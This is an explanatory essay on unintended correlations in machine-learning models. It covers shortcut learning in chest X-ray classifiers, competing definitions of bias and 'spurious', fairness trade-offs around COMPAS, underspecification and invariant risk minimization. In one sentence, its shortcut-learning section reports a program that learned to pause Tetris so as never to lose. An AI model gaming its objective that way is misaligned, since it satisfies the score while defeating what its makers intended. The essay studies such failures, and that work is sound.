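# Removing every unintended correlation a model learns: whether it is possible and whether it is wise

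## How models come to rely on correlations nobody intended

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots are all machine-learning models. The makers supply the examples and a way of scoring answers, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the model to score better. The trained model usually does roughly the job its makers intended, but it also relies on correlations they did not intend, such as that cows stand on grass or that a certain wording in a question tends to go with the answer "yes". Researchers have studied these correlations under many names, including dataset bias, shortcut learning and spurious correlation, and have developed many methods for removing them.

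### What training rewards

The program contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. DenseNet-121, a common image classifier, has about seven million, and language models have billions. Training runs an example through the program, compares the output with the right answer, and computes a penalty for the difference, called the loss. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After many thousands of rounds, the outputs fit the examples. When there are no right answers to compare with, as when a program learns to play a game, training instead uses a score, called the reward, and makes actions that earned a higher reward more likely.

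For a classifier, the quantity that training drives down is the average loss over the n examples:

L = (1/n) · Σ loss( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its right answer and f(xᵢ) the model's output. The formula has no term for *why* an output came out right. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, draw the consequence: if some incidental attribute of the inputs goes closely with the right answers, and is easier to learn than the intended evidence, the model will put the attribute first.

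A feature is any property of an input that a model can use to produce its output. Features of a chest X-ray include the brightness of one pixel, a pale patch in the left lung, and the hospital where it was taken.

### A classifier that recognises the hospital

That last feature caused trouble in a study that researchers still cite as the standard case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. The network reached 0.931 on new scans from the same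 two hospitals, but 0.815 on scans from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

The two training hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia, with the diagnosis on 34.2% of scans from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH. A rule that uses no information about the lungs, and ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, therefore has an AUC of 0.861. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the scans with pneumonia, and the NIH about 80% of those without. If we draw one scan with pneumonia and one without at random, the probability that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH is 0.91 × 0.80, or 0.73, and the rule ranks all such pairs correctly. In about a quarter of draws, both scans come from the same hospital and the rule is right half the time, which adds another 0.13.

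Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the scans from each of the two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame to mark left and right. But the token was not necessary, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later reported that a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the middle of the picture was enough to separate scans taken in Boston or Stanford from scans taken in Maryland or Spain. It also reported near-perfect information about the hospital inside networks trained only to detect disease.

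A model may be able to recognise the hospital without using it to predict pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues ran a further experiment. They assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the patients with pneumonia were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
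|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates the network did about as well away as at home. The more the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network looked at home, and the gap to Indiana opened up. (The Indiana figures are rough, because that collection held only 39 cases of pneumonia. The gap itself is statistically solid in all four unequal sets.)

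The network fails in Indiana because every scan there comes from Indiana, so recognizing the hospital no longer helps it rank one patient above another, and the part of its score that came from ranking hospitals disappears. For the same reason, its score dropped from 0.931 to 0.805 when it was tested on Mount Sinai's scans alone and to 0.733 on the NIH's alone, even though it had trained on scans from both. The network had learned something about lungs, but a good deal less than a reader would infer from the 0.931.

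A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. It can occur even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward patients from emergency patients every time because the two departments used machines from different makers. The two groups also had different rates of pneumonia. Newer networks still have trouble with distribution shift. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven designs on each of four public collections. One network scored 0.944 on the Spanish collection it was trained on, but only 0.646 on Stanford's scans and 0.578 on Boston's. Some networks trained on Stanford's collection did better on the Spanish one, however. Hospitals also differ in their patients and labelling, so shortcuts may not explain all of the loss.

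### Correlation, cause and "spurious"

Pneumonia produces a pale patch on the scan in both New York and Indiana. The metal token has no such connection to the disease, since placing Mount Sinai's token beside a healthy patient does nothing to the lungs. The token and the disease were correlated because Mount Sinai took most of its scans on portable machines, from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and because its labels counted a scan as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The correlation was real, but it depended on where patients were scanned and how their reports were labelled, and these practices differ between hospitals.

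The patch is a core feature because it determines the right answer even when conditions change. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data, but not for a reason that carries over to new conditions.

Authors do not all use "spurious" this way. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls a correlation spurious when no causal relation stands behind it. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) reserves the word for non-causal features that the classifier has learned to use. The definitions usually cover the same cases, but they can disagree. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which shows on the scan. Because this causal relation exists in every hospital, the correlation between tube and collapsed lung may well pass the causal test. Yet Zech and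 colleagues warn that a model that looks for the tube could miss the patient who has just arrived in the emergency department, who most needs the diagnosis. The correlation therefore fails the test of carrying over to new conditions when those conditions include untreated patients.

An unintended correlation is a broader category that covers any regularity a model has learned and uses although its makers did not mean it to, whether or not it does harm. Many are harmless. Lynch and colleagues note that people, too, use context to make decisions. A doctor who knows that a third of the patients on a ward have pneumonia is right to suspect it more readily there, and a network that learns the same base rate is not obviously making a mistake, provided it is used only on that ward. Bias in the moral or legal sense is a separate category, meaning a regularity that wrongs people by some stated standard.

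### Shortcuts, and why the easy feature wins

The X-ray network had a lot of company. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the general statement: failures that separate fields had filed under separate names were one phenomenon. Their cases include classifiers that miss a cow on a beach, a language model that judged arguments by the presence of the word "not", and a program that learned to pause Tetris so as never to lose. A shortcut, in their definition, is a decision rule that does well on test examples drawn from the same source as the training data and fails when the conditions change. (Their retelling of the pneumonia case, in which the network predicts well "without learning much about pneumonia at all", goes somewhat further than the scores within each hospital allow.)

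"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a toy example in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). When several different rules fit the training data equally well, this is called underspecification. Nothing in the pictures showed that people intended the network to use shape, and there are proofs that data alone cannot identify the intended rule without added assumptions.

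When several rules fit the training data equally well, which one a model learns depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its built-in preference among those rules. This bias comes from the network's design, the loss and the details of the adjustment procedure; Geirhos and colleagues count the choice of training data as well. The network in the toy case had a separate weight for every pixel, which made position easy to use. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole picture, could not have taken that shortcut, as they point out, so it would have had to find a different rule in the same pictures.

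In practice, networks tend to rely on simple features, partly because training with the usual loss tends to stop them learning more once they have found a simple predictor that works. If a network can already predict most of the answers from the hospital, little error remains to train it to detect the faint patch in the lung.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that are usually mixed together: how reliably a feature predicts the answer, and how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They generated artificial data with two features. The core feature gave the right answer 90% of the time. The other, the shortcut, was right less often, but they could make its signal stronger at will. Because a statistically ideal classifier also makes some use of the shortcut, they counted only a network's reliance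 on it beyond that ideal. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong, the networks relied on it too much. Linear models showed hardly any such bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more of it. For simplified two-layer networks, they could derive the difference mathematically. The tendency therefore comes partly from the kind of network nearly everyone uses, and not only from sloppy data.

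This fits the X-rays rather well, since traces of the hospital cover most of the image, while pneumonia may be one dim area. Compton and colleagues measured accuracy for the sick and the healthy at each of two hospitals and took the lowest of the four figures. Adding the second hospital's scans to the training data lowered that figure in 43% of their settings, even though the test scans came from the same two hospitals. It often fell for pneumonia but almost never for enlarged hearts, which are easier to detect. The researchers suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that a network relies less on traces of the hospital when the disease is easy to detect.

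A model can learn a correlation that appears in very few training examples. Yang and colleagues added an artificial pattern to a few training pictures of one class. With some patterns, altering one to three pictures out of 50,000 or more was enough for a network to start associating the pattern with the class.

### Large models still do it

Large models still rely on unintended correlations. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four large commercial models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini, on six benchmarks of visual understanding, but left out the images without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The team then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat every leading model in the comparison on held-out questions, and beat radiologists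 by more than 10% on average.

This shows only that the shortcut is available, not that a model uses it when it also has the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly by keeping the question fixed and swapping in another patient's scan for which the right answer was the opposite. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question. Four of the eight systems did respond to the image, but they kept about half of their previously correct answers after the swap made those answers wrong. Some of these errors may come from an inability to see the finding, which this test can't distinguish from reliance on the wording. Still, a text-only model outscored two of the systems that received the scans.

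Geirhos and colleagues thought that overcoming shortcut learning entirely might be impossible. It is unclear whether anyone can find and remove every unintended correlation in a model, since 64 pixels can be enough to identify a hospital and three pictures can be enough to create a new association. Removing them all may also be unwise, because some, like the base rate on a hospital ward, improve the model's answers.

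## Deciding which unintended correlations are harmful

Anyone who wants to remove a model's unintended correlations first has to decide which are faults. People often call such a fault a "bias", but the word is a poor guide because only some of its meanings imply that anything is wrong.

### Several meanings of "bias"

In machine learning, a bias can be a preference that a model needs in order to make predictions. A learning method's inductive bias is one example. Another is autocorrect's preference for "the" over "teh", without which it would be useless (Emory and Grossman, 2026, *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*). In statistics, a bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. In computer ethics, the word often means an injustice. One long-standing definition in that field counts a system as biased only if it discriminates against some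 people both systematically and unfairly. This excludes systematic errors that treat nobody unfairly, as well as single unfair decisions.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, bring these meanings together by defining bias as deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. In the US figures they cite, women make up 7.8% of the workforce in aerospace engineering and 97% in speech and language pathology. Both shares deviate from women's share of the general population, but whether either deviation is a moral bias depends on what a just distribution of jobs would look like and how the disparity came about. A self-driving car trained only on Pittsburgh traffic may be unbiased as a model of driving there but biased as a model of driving in the United States.

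Stinson (2022) also argues, in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*, that a statistical bias can lead to a moral one. Danks and London imagine a healthcare system that moves from a research hospital to a rural clinic but still bases its estimates on the research hospital's resources. The estimates are inaccurate, so the system allocates care badly.

Some biases are useful. Statisticians sometimes choose a biased estimator because its results vary less from one small sample to the next. A developer might deliberately train a healthcare system on data that show a fairer distribution of care than the real one, so that the system does not perpetuate an unjust status quo. Danks and London conclude that we should not assume that eliminating every algorithmic bias would be beneficial, even if it were possible.

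### Prejudice as a learned regularity

Models learn prejudice the same way they learn everything else. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) showed this with GloVe, a widely used word embedding. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers based on which other words appear near it in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The paper tested a version with 300 numbers per word, built from about 840 billion words of web text.

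To find out whether a word w goes more closely with one set of words, A, than with another, B, they computed

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

where cos is a standard measure of how similar two lists are. If A contains pleasant words and B unpleasant ones, a high score means that w keeps pleasant company. They then compared the average scores of two groups of words, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the scores to get an effect size. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect.

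In the embedding, flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. Names common among European Americans were more strongly associated with pleasantness than names common among African Americans, with an effect size of 1.41. The embedding also contained accurate information about the labour market. Across 50 occupations, the association between an occupation's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its US workers who were women.

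The association with flowers is harmless, the one with names is a prejudice, and the one with occupations is roughly true, but the calculation does not distinguish between them. Caliskan and colleagues use evidence from outside the model to decide which associations are harmful. They use "bias" for prior information in general, which they consider necessary for intelligent action, and call a bias "stereotyped" when it comes from aspects of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour. As an example of such behaviour, they cite an experiment in which economists answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. When Caliskan and colleagues tested names from that experiment, they found the same bias in the embedding.

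An accurate correlation can still be harmful. The share of women in an occupation is useful to someone who asks about the labour market, but a résumé screener that used it to rank applicants would disadvantage women in every male-dominated occupation.

### Intended and harmful are separate questions

Whether the makers intended a regularity and whether it does harm are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

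| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Autocorrect prefers "the" to "teh" | A hiring model faithfully predicts the decisions of recruiters who discriminated |
| **Unintended** | A word embedding associates flowers with pleasant words | A résumé screener built on a word embedding favours European American names |

Suppose that an employer trains a model on past applications to predict which candidates its recruiters would invite, and that the recruiters behaved like those in the résumé experiment. An applicant's name helps to predict their decisions, so training rewards the model for using it. The model does exactly what its makers asked for. It would also do well on new decisions by the same recruiters, because the fault lies in the decisions it learned to predict. (If the makers say that they really wanted to find good employees, and used past decisions only as a stand-in,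 then the same regularity becomes unintended. The row depends on how the makers describe their aim.)

Removing every unintended correlation would therefore remove both the harmless association with flowers and the prejudice about names, but it would not change the hiring model.

Emory and Grossman write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias. The hiring model seems to be a counterexample, since its predictions match the records. It is statistically biased only relative to some other standard, such as the decisions fair recruiters would have made. Danks and London allow for a model that is statistically unbiased but still violates a legal standard because it uses information the law does not permit. Leaving that information out may make the predictions less accurate, so the developer has to choose which standard to violate.

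Danks and London also describe a harder case, in which gender correlates with a trait that affects job performance, and an employer could fairly consider the trait but cannot measure it. They leave open whether a model may use gender as a substitute.

Emory and Grossman summarise the two forms of illegal discrimination that US courts recognise. Disparate treatment is a decision that intentionally disadvantages a protected group. Disparate impact is a discriminatory effect of a practice that looks neutral. It does not require intent, so it can cover correlations that nobody meant a model to learn.

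The International Organization for Standardization uses a much broader definition. Its 2022 text, which Emory and Grossman quote, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups" compared with others. The definition does not mention harm or fairness, and it covers autocorrect as well as the hiring model. Removing all bias in this sense would remove much of what makes the model work.

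### The dispute over "spurious"

Researchers also disagree about what it means to call a correlation "spurious", though the word sounds purely technical and so seems to avoid these moral questions. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) found three definitions in research on language.

One definition covers features that correlate with an answer for no apparent reason. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The words "cat" and "sleeping" correlate with contradiction only because of how people wrote the sentences. The word "not" is a less clear case, because it also correlates with contradiction but someone could reasonably call that connection genuine.

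A second definition covers correlations that do not hold in general, which can include features that predict the answer for a good reason. "Amazing" in a film review normally signals praise, but it misleads when the reviewer is being sarcastic or writes "not amazing". Someone still has to decide how often a correlation can fail before it counts as harmful.

The strictest definition comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They hold that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the answer is spurious. With two possible answers, a dataset without spurious correlations would satisfy

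p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

for every word xᵢ, meaning that the presence of any one word leaves both answers equally likely. Their argument is that meaning comes from the way words combine. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a hostile review, and does not judge a review by that word alone. A model that does so has learned how reviewers tend to use the word, which is different from learning how sentences express an opinion.

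By this standard, SNLI has a very large number of spurious correlations, some with words as ordinary as "for", "to" and "there", and models use them. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a language model trained on SNLI. On average, words with strong statistical links to an answer raised the model's probability for that answer by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with weak links did, depending on the answer.

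Yet Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on the word "amazing" helps if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately. It is a fault only if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their definition, like the word "unintended", therefore depends on what a model's makers want. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that the same reasoning applies to phrases, and that a model without any such correlations would lack ordinary default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive gifts.

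In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that the strict definition treats very different correlations alike. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment in sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentence positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" usually does not. Eisenstein therefore asks the causal question of whether changing only the feature would change the answer. He uses a toy language to show that correlation and causal sensitivity can each occur without the other.

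Suppose 80% of sentences about pizza are positive and 80% of sentences about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" is then good evidence that a sentence is positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence doesn't change its sentiment. The choice of food is correlated with sentiment but doesn't cause it, and a model that relies on this correlation will fail on reviews by people who prefer sushi.

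Now suppose the language has four equally common kinds of sentence. "It is great" and "it isn't disappointing" are positive, while "it is disappointing" and "it isn't great" are negative. The word "great" appears in one positive kind and one negative kind, so its presence alone doesn't predict the sentiment. The same is true of "isn't". Yet swapping "great" and "disappointing" reverses the sentiment of every sentence, so the sentiment is causally sensitive to a word it isn't correlated with.

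The correlations vanish only because the four kinds are exactly balanced. Real language has many more constructions, and Eisenstein argues that such a balance will almost never occur. The strict definition will therefore flag nearly every word, and only some of the correlations it flags will be worth removing. To find them, somebody has to know something about the task, for example that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who acted in the film. Eisenstein's main claim is that any meaningful definition of "spurious" requires such knowledge.

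His causal test cannot distinguish "isn't" from "great", since changing either one reverses the sentiment, so researchers who object when a model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction need some further reason. In X-rays, the disease causes the features, so the test has to check for causation in that direction. It then accepts the chest tube as a legitimate feature, even though relying on it endangers untreated patients. He acknowledges that complete causal models of language are unlikely ever to exist, so in practice people can test only a few chosen features.

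### Measures of fairness can conflict

Even if everyone agrees to remove only the correlations that lead to unfair treatment of groups of people, there are several ways to measure unfairness, and reducing it by one measure can increase it by another.

The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica looked at defendants who had not gone on to reoffend, and reported that COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same proportion of high-risk defendants in each had reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, using an equation that connects four quantities:

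- p, the base rate, is the proportion of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of those rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the proportion of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the proportion of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates a fraction 1 − FNR of them high-risk. The number of true positives is therefore

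TP = pN × (1 − FNR).

The other (1 − p)N people do not reoffend, and the number of false positives among them is

FP = (1 − p)N × FPR.

Since PPV = TP / (TP + FP), it follows that FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Substituting the two expressions above and dividing by (1 − p)N gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool makes no false positives at all. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, two groups of 1,000 people might look like this:

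| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (0.5) | 200 (0.2) |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| FPR | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

Non-reoffenders in group A are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as non-reoffenders in group B. The tool could lower group A's false positive rate to 0.05, matching group B's, and keep 80% of group A's high-risk ratings correct, but it would then miss 80% of the reoffenders in group A. It could instead raise group B's false positive rate to 0.20, matching group A's, while missing the same share of group B's reoffenders as before, but then only half of group B's high-risk ratings would be correct.

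In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, the base rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal for both groups, the equation would put the false positive rate for Black defendants at about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

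*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for tools that output a probability. Such a tool can satisfy three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The first condition, calibration within groups, means that 70% of the people in either group who receive a score of 0.7 reoffend. The second, balance for the positive class, means that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, means the same for non-reoffenders.

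A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate. If reoffenders have an average score of s₊ and non-reoffenders an average score of s₋, then

p = p × s₊ + (1 − p) × s₋, and so p/(1 − p) = s₋/(1 − s₊).

The two balance conditions make the right-hand side the same for both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where s₊ is 1 and s₋ is 0. The theorem applies no matter how the scores are produced, so a human judge who assigns probabilities faces the same conflict.

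The base rates also need scrutiny, because Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, and arrests depend on policing as well as crime. If the police arrest members of one group more readily, a well-calibrated score will predict the extra arrests too, much as the hiring model predicts the recruiters' decisions.

### Choosing a measure that fits the harm

The conflict is smaller when the base rates are closer. In the example above, base rates of 0.5 and 0.45 would give false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.16. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small disparities and found many models that were approximately fair by several conflicting measures at once. This is compatible with the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect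 prediction, and the requirement becomes stricter as the permitted disparity shrinks.

A disparity may look small as a difference but large as a ratio. False positive rates of 0.20 and 0.05 differ by 15 percentage points, while rates of 0.02 and 0.005 differ by only 1.5, but in both cases one group's rate is four times the other's. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) uses ratios, arguing that differences can obscure disproportionate harm when the rates are low.

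Where the measures conflict, a developer can choose the one that fits the harm. In sentencing, there is good reason to care about false positives. Chouldechova analyses a simple policy under which defendants rated high-risk receive a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups equals the extra sentence multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating adds two years, the rates of 0.20 and 0.05 mean non-reoffenders in group A serve 3.6 months longer on average.

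Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are instead used to direct people to programmes that may help them avoid reoffending. A high-risk rating is then arguably a benefit, and the people with most to lose are those the tool wrongly rates low-risk. In hiring and university admissions, the law may require equal acceptance rates, a standard Chouldechova finds hard to justify for predicting crime.

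*Measuring the right thing* (2025) tries to derive the choice from the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives special weight to the position of the worst-off. For a case in which unequal false positive rates had caused the harm, it concludes that those rates should be equal.

Researchers using this approach still disagree, even about COMPAS. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) calls it widely accepted that a measure based on error rates is inappropriate there, which seems to conflict with Chouldechova's sentencing example. The philosopher Brian Hedden has questioned whether a system must satisfy the most widely used statistical measures to be fair. His critics reply, in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that his argument does not apply to most machine-learning systems now in use. Some researchers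 would leave the choice of measure to policymakers.

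## Whether the data can show which correlations are unintended

After deciding which correlations would be faults, the makers of a model have to find out which ones it has learned. In general, no program can identify the unintended ones from the training data alone, because the same data are compatible with different intentions. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely what extra information would help.

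### Why learning needs assumptions

*Evaluation and Selection of Biases* (1995) gives the example of a learner that must work out which toy blocks are stable on a table. It can perceive a block's size, colour and shape, but has not been told that only shape matters. Suppose each property has two possible values, making eight kinds of block, and the learner has seen five of them.

| Block | Stable? |
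|---|---|
| Small blue ball | No |
| Large blue ball | No |
| Small red ball | No |
| Small red cube | Yes |
| Large red cube | Yes |
| Large red ball | Not yet seen |
| Small blue cube | Not yet seen |
| Large blue cube | Not yet seen |

A rule assigns "stable" or "unstable" to each of the eight kinds of block, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The five observations fix five of the answers and leave three open, so 2³ = 8 rules fit the observations. For each unseen kind, four of these rules give "stable" and four give "unstable". Seeing a sixth kind would cut the eight rules to four, but those four would still split evenly on each of the two remaining kinds.

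A learner that treats all eight rules alike therefore has no reason to prefer either answer about a new block. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) is the classic statement of this argument, and Riddle (1999) writes in lecture notes that a learner without prior assumptions has "no rational basis" for classifying unseen cases. David Wolpert's related no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 shows that, averaged over all possible rules, every learning method does equally well on cases outside its training data. One method can beat another on some rules only by doing worse on others, which is why Ye and colleagues stress the importance of inductive bias.

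Adding an assumption can rule out some of the rules. Riddle's example is an algorithm that considers only rules of the form "this property and that property". Two of the eight rules have that form: "cubes are stable" and "red cubes are stable". Both predict that the large red ball will be unstable, so the assumption settles that case. They disagree about blue cubes, and the data can't show which is right because every cube so far has been red.

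Now suppose the learner had never seen the small red ball. Every cube would be red and every ball blue, so "red blocks are stable" would fit as well as "cubes are stable". A million more red cubes and blue balls would not help, because both rules give the same answer for each one and so have the same loss. If two features agree in all the training data, no amount of such data can show which one the makers meant.

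### Models that score the same and behave differently

Features in real data seldom agree perfectly, but the ambiguity is still large enough to matter. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training the same model many times on the same data. They changed only arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the parameters, among other things. They checked that the copies scored about equally on ordinary test data, then gave them stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not measure.

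Fifty copies of a common image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more in their scores on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

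The team also made 100 copies of the language model BERT that rated how similar two sentences were. They compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two ratings followed the real share of women in each profession fairly closely in some copies, with a correlation of 0.7, but the correlation was only 0.3 in others. Yet all the copies did about equally well at the task itself, scoring between 0.87 and 0.90.

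Even a complete inspection of the training data would not show how much a particular copy of the model relies on gender. To find that out, someone has to think of gender as a possibility and test that copy for reliance on it.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where an unintended feature improves the score. With underspecification, a model that behaves as intended may score as well as the others, and training has no way to pick it out. In the other cases, a model that ignores the feature scores worse. For example, some photographs of skin lesions contain ink marks that doctors drew around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show, so the most accurate possible model for those photographs has to use the ink. The hospital in the pneumonia study was also a feature of this kind.

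A simple epidemic model shows how outside knowledge can resolve the ambiguity. In this model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the number of days they remain infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day. The case counts reveal this rate, but not β and D separately. A rate of 0.1 fits β = 0.6 with D = 2, and it fits β = 0.15 with D = 20 just as well. The share of the population infected at the peak is

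1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

which is about 1.5% if people are infectious for 2 days and about 30% if they are infectious for 20. Epidemiologists narrow down D by studying how the virus behaves in patients, and β with data on how often people meet.

### Comparing environments

Another way to get more information is to record where the data came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a classifier that tells cows from camels. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in another 90% do. The correlation between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, while the shape of a cow stays the same. Each country is an environment, meaning one source or setting of training data, and they propose keeping only the correlations that are stable across environments.

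Standard practice is to mix examples from different sources, which destroys the information about which correlations hold in every source. For example, MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, mixes examples from different writers so that its training and test sets resemble each other, and nobody can then tell which regularities held for every writer.

A small example from the same paper shows what stability looks like. Y is the quantity to predict, X₁ is one of its causes, and X₂ is one of its consequences, as a chest tube is a consequence of a collapsed lung:

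Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ itself also has variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The most accurate linear prediction uses both features:

Y ≈ X₁ / (σ² + 1) + X₂ · σ² / (σ² + 1)

The best weight on X₂ is 10/11, or 0.91, in one environment and 20/21, or 0.95, in the other. A prediction from X₁ alone is less accurate in both environments, but its best weight is exactly 1 in each. This prediction will keep working in a new environment where something other than Y determines X₂.

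Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, turns this into a training method. It divides the model into a part Φ, which converts the input into a set of features, and a final classifier w, which converts the features into an answer. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

such that w minimises Rₑ(v ∘ Φ) over all classifiers v, for every training environment e.

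In other words, the features must be such that one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Grass fails this condition, because the best weight to put on it differs between countries. The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation. They multiply the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

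If scaling the model's output slightly up or down would reduce the loss in one environment, the derivative in that environment is not zero and the training objective includes a penalty. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

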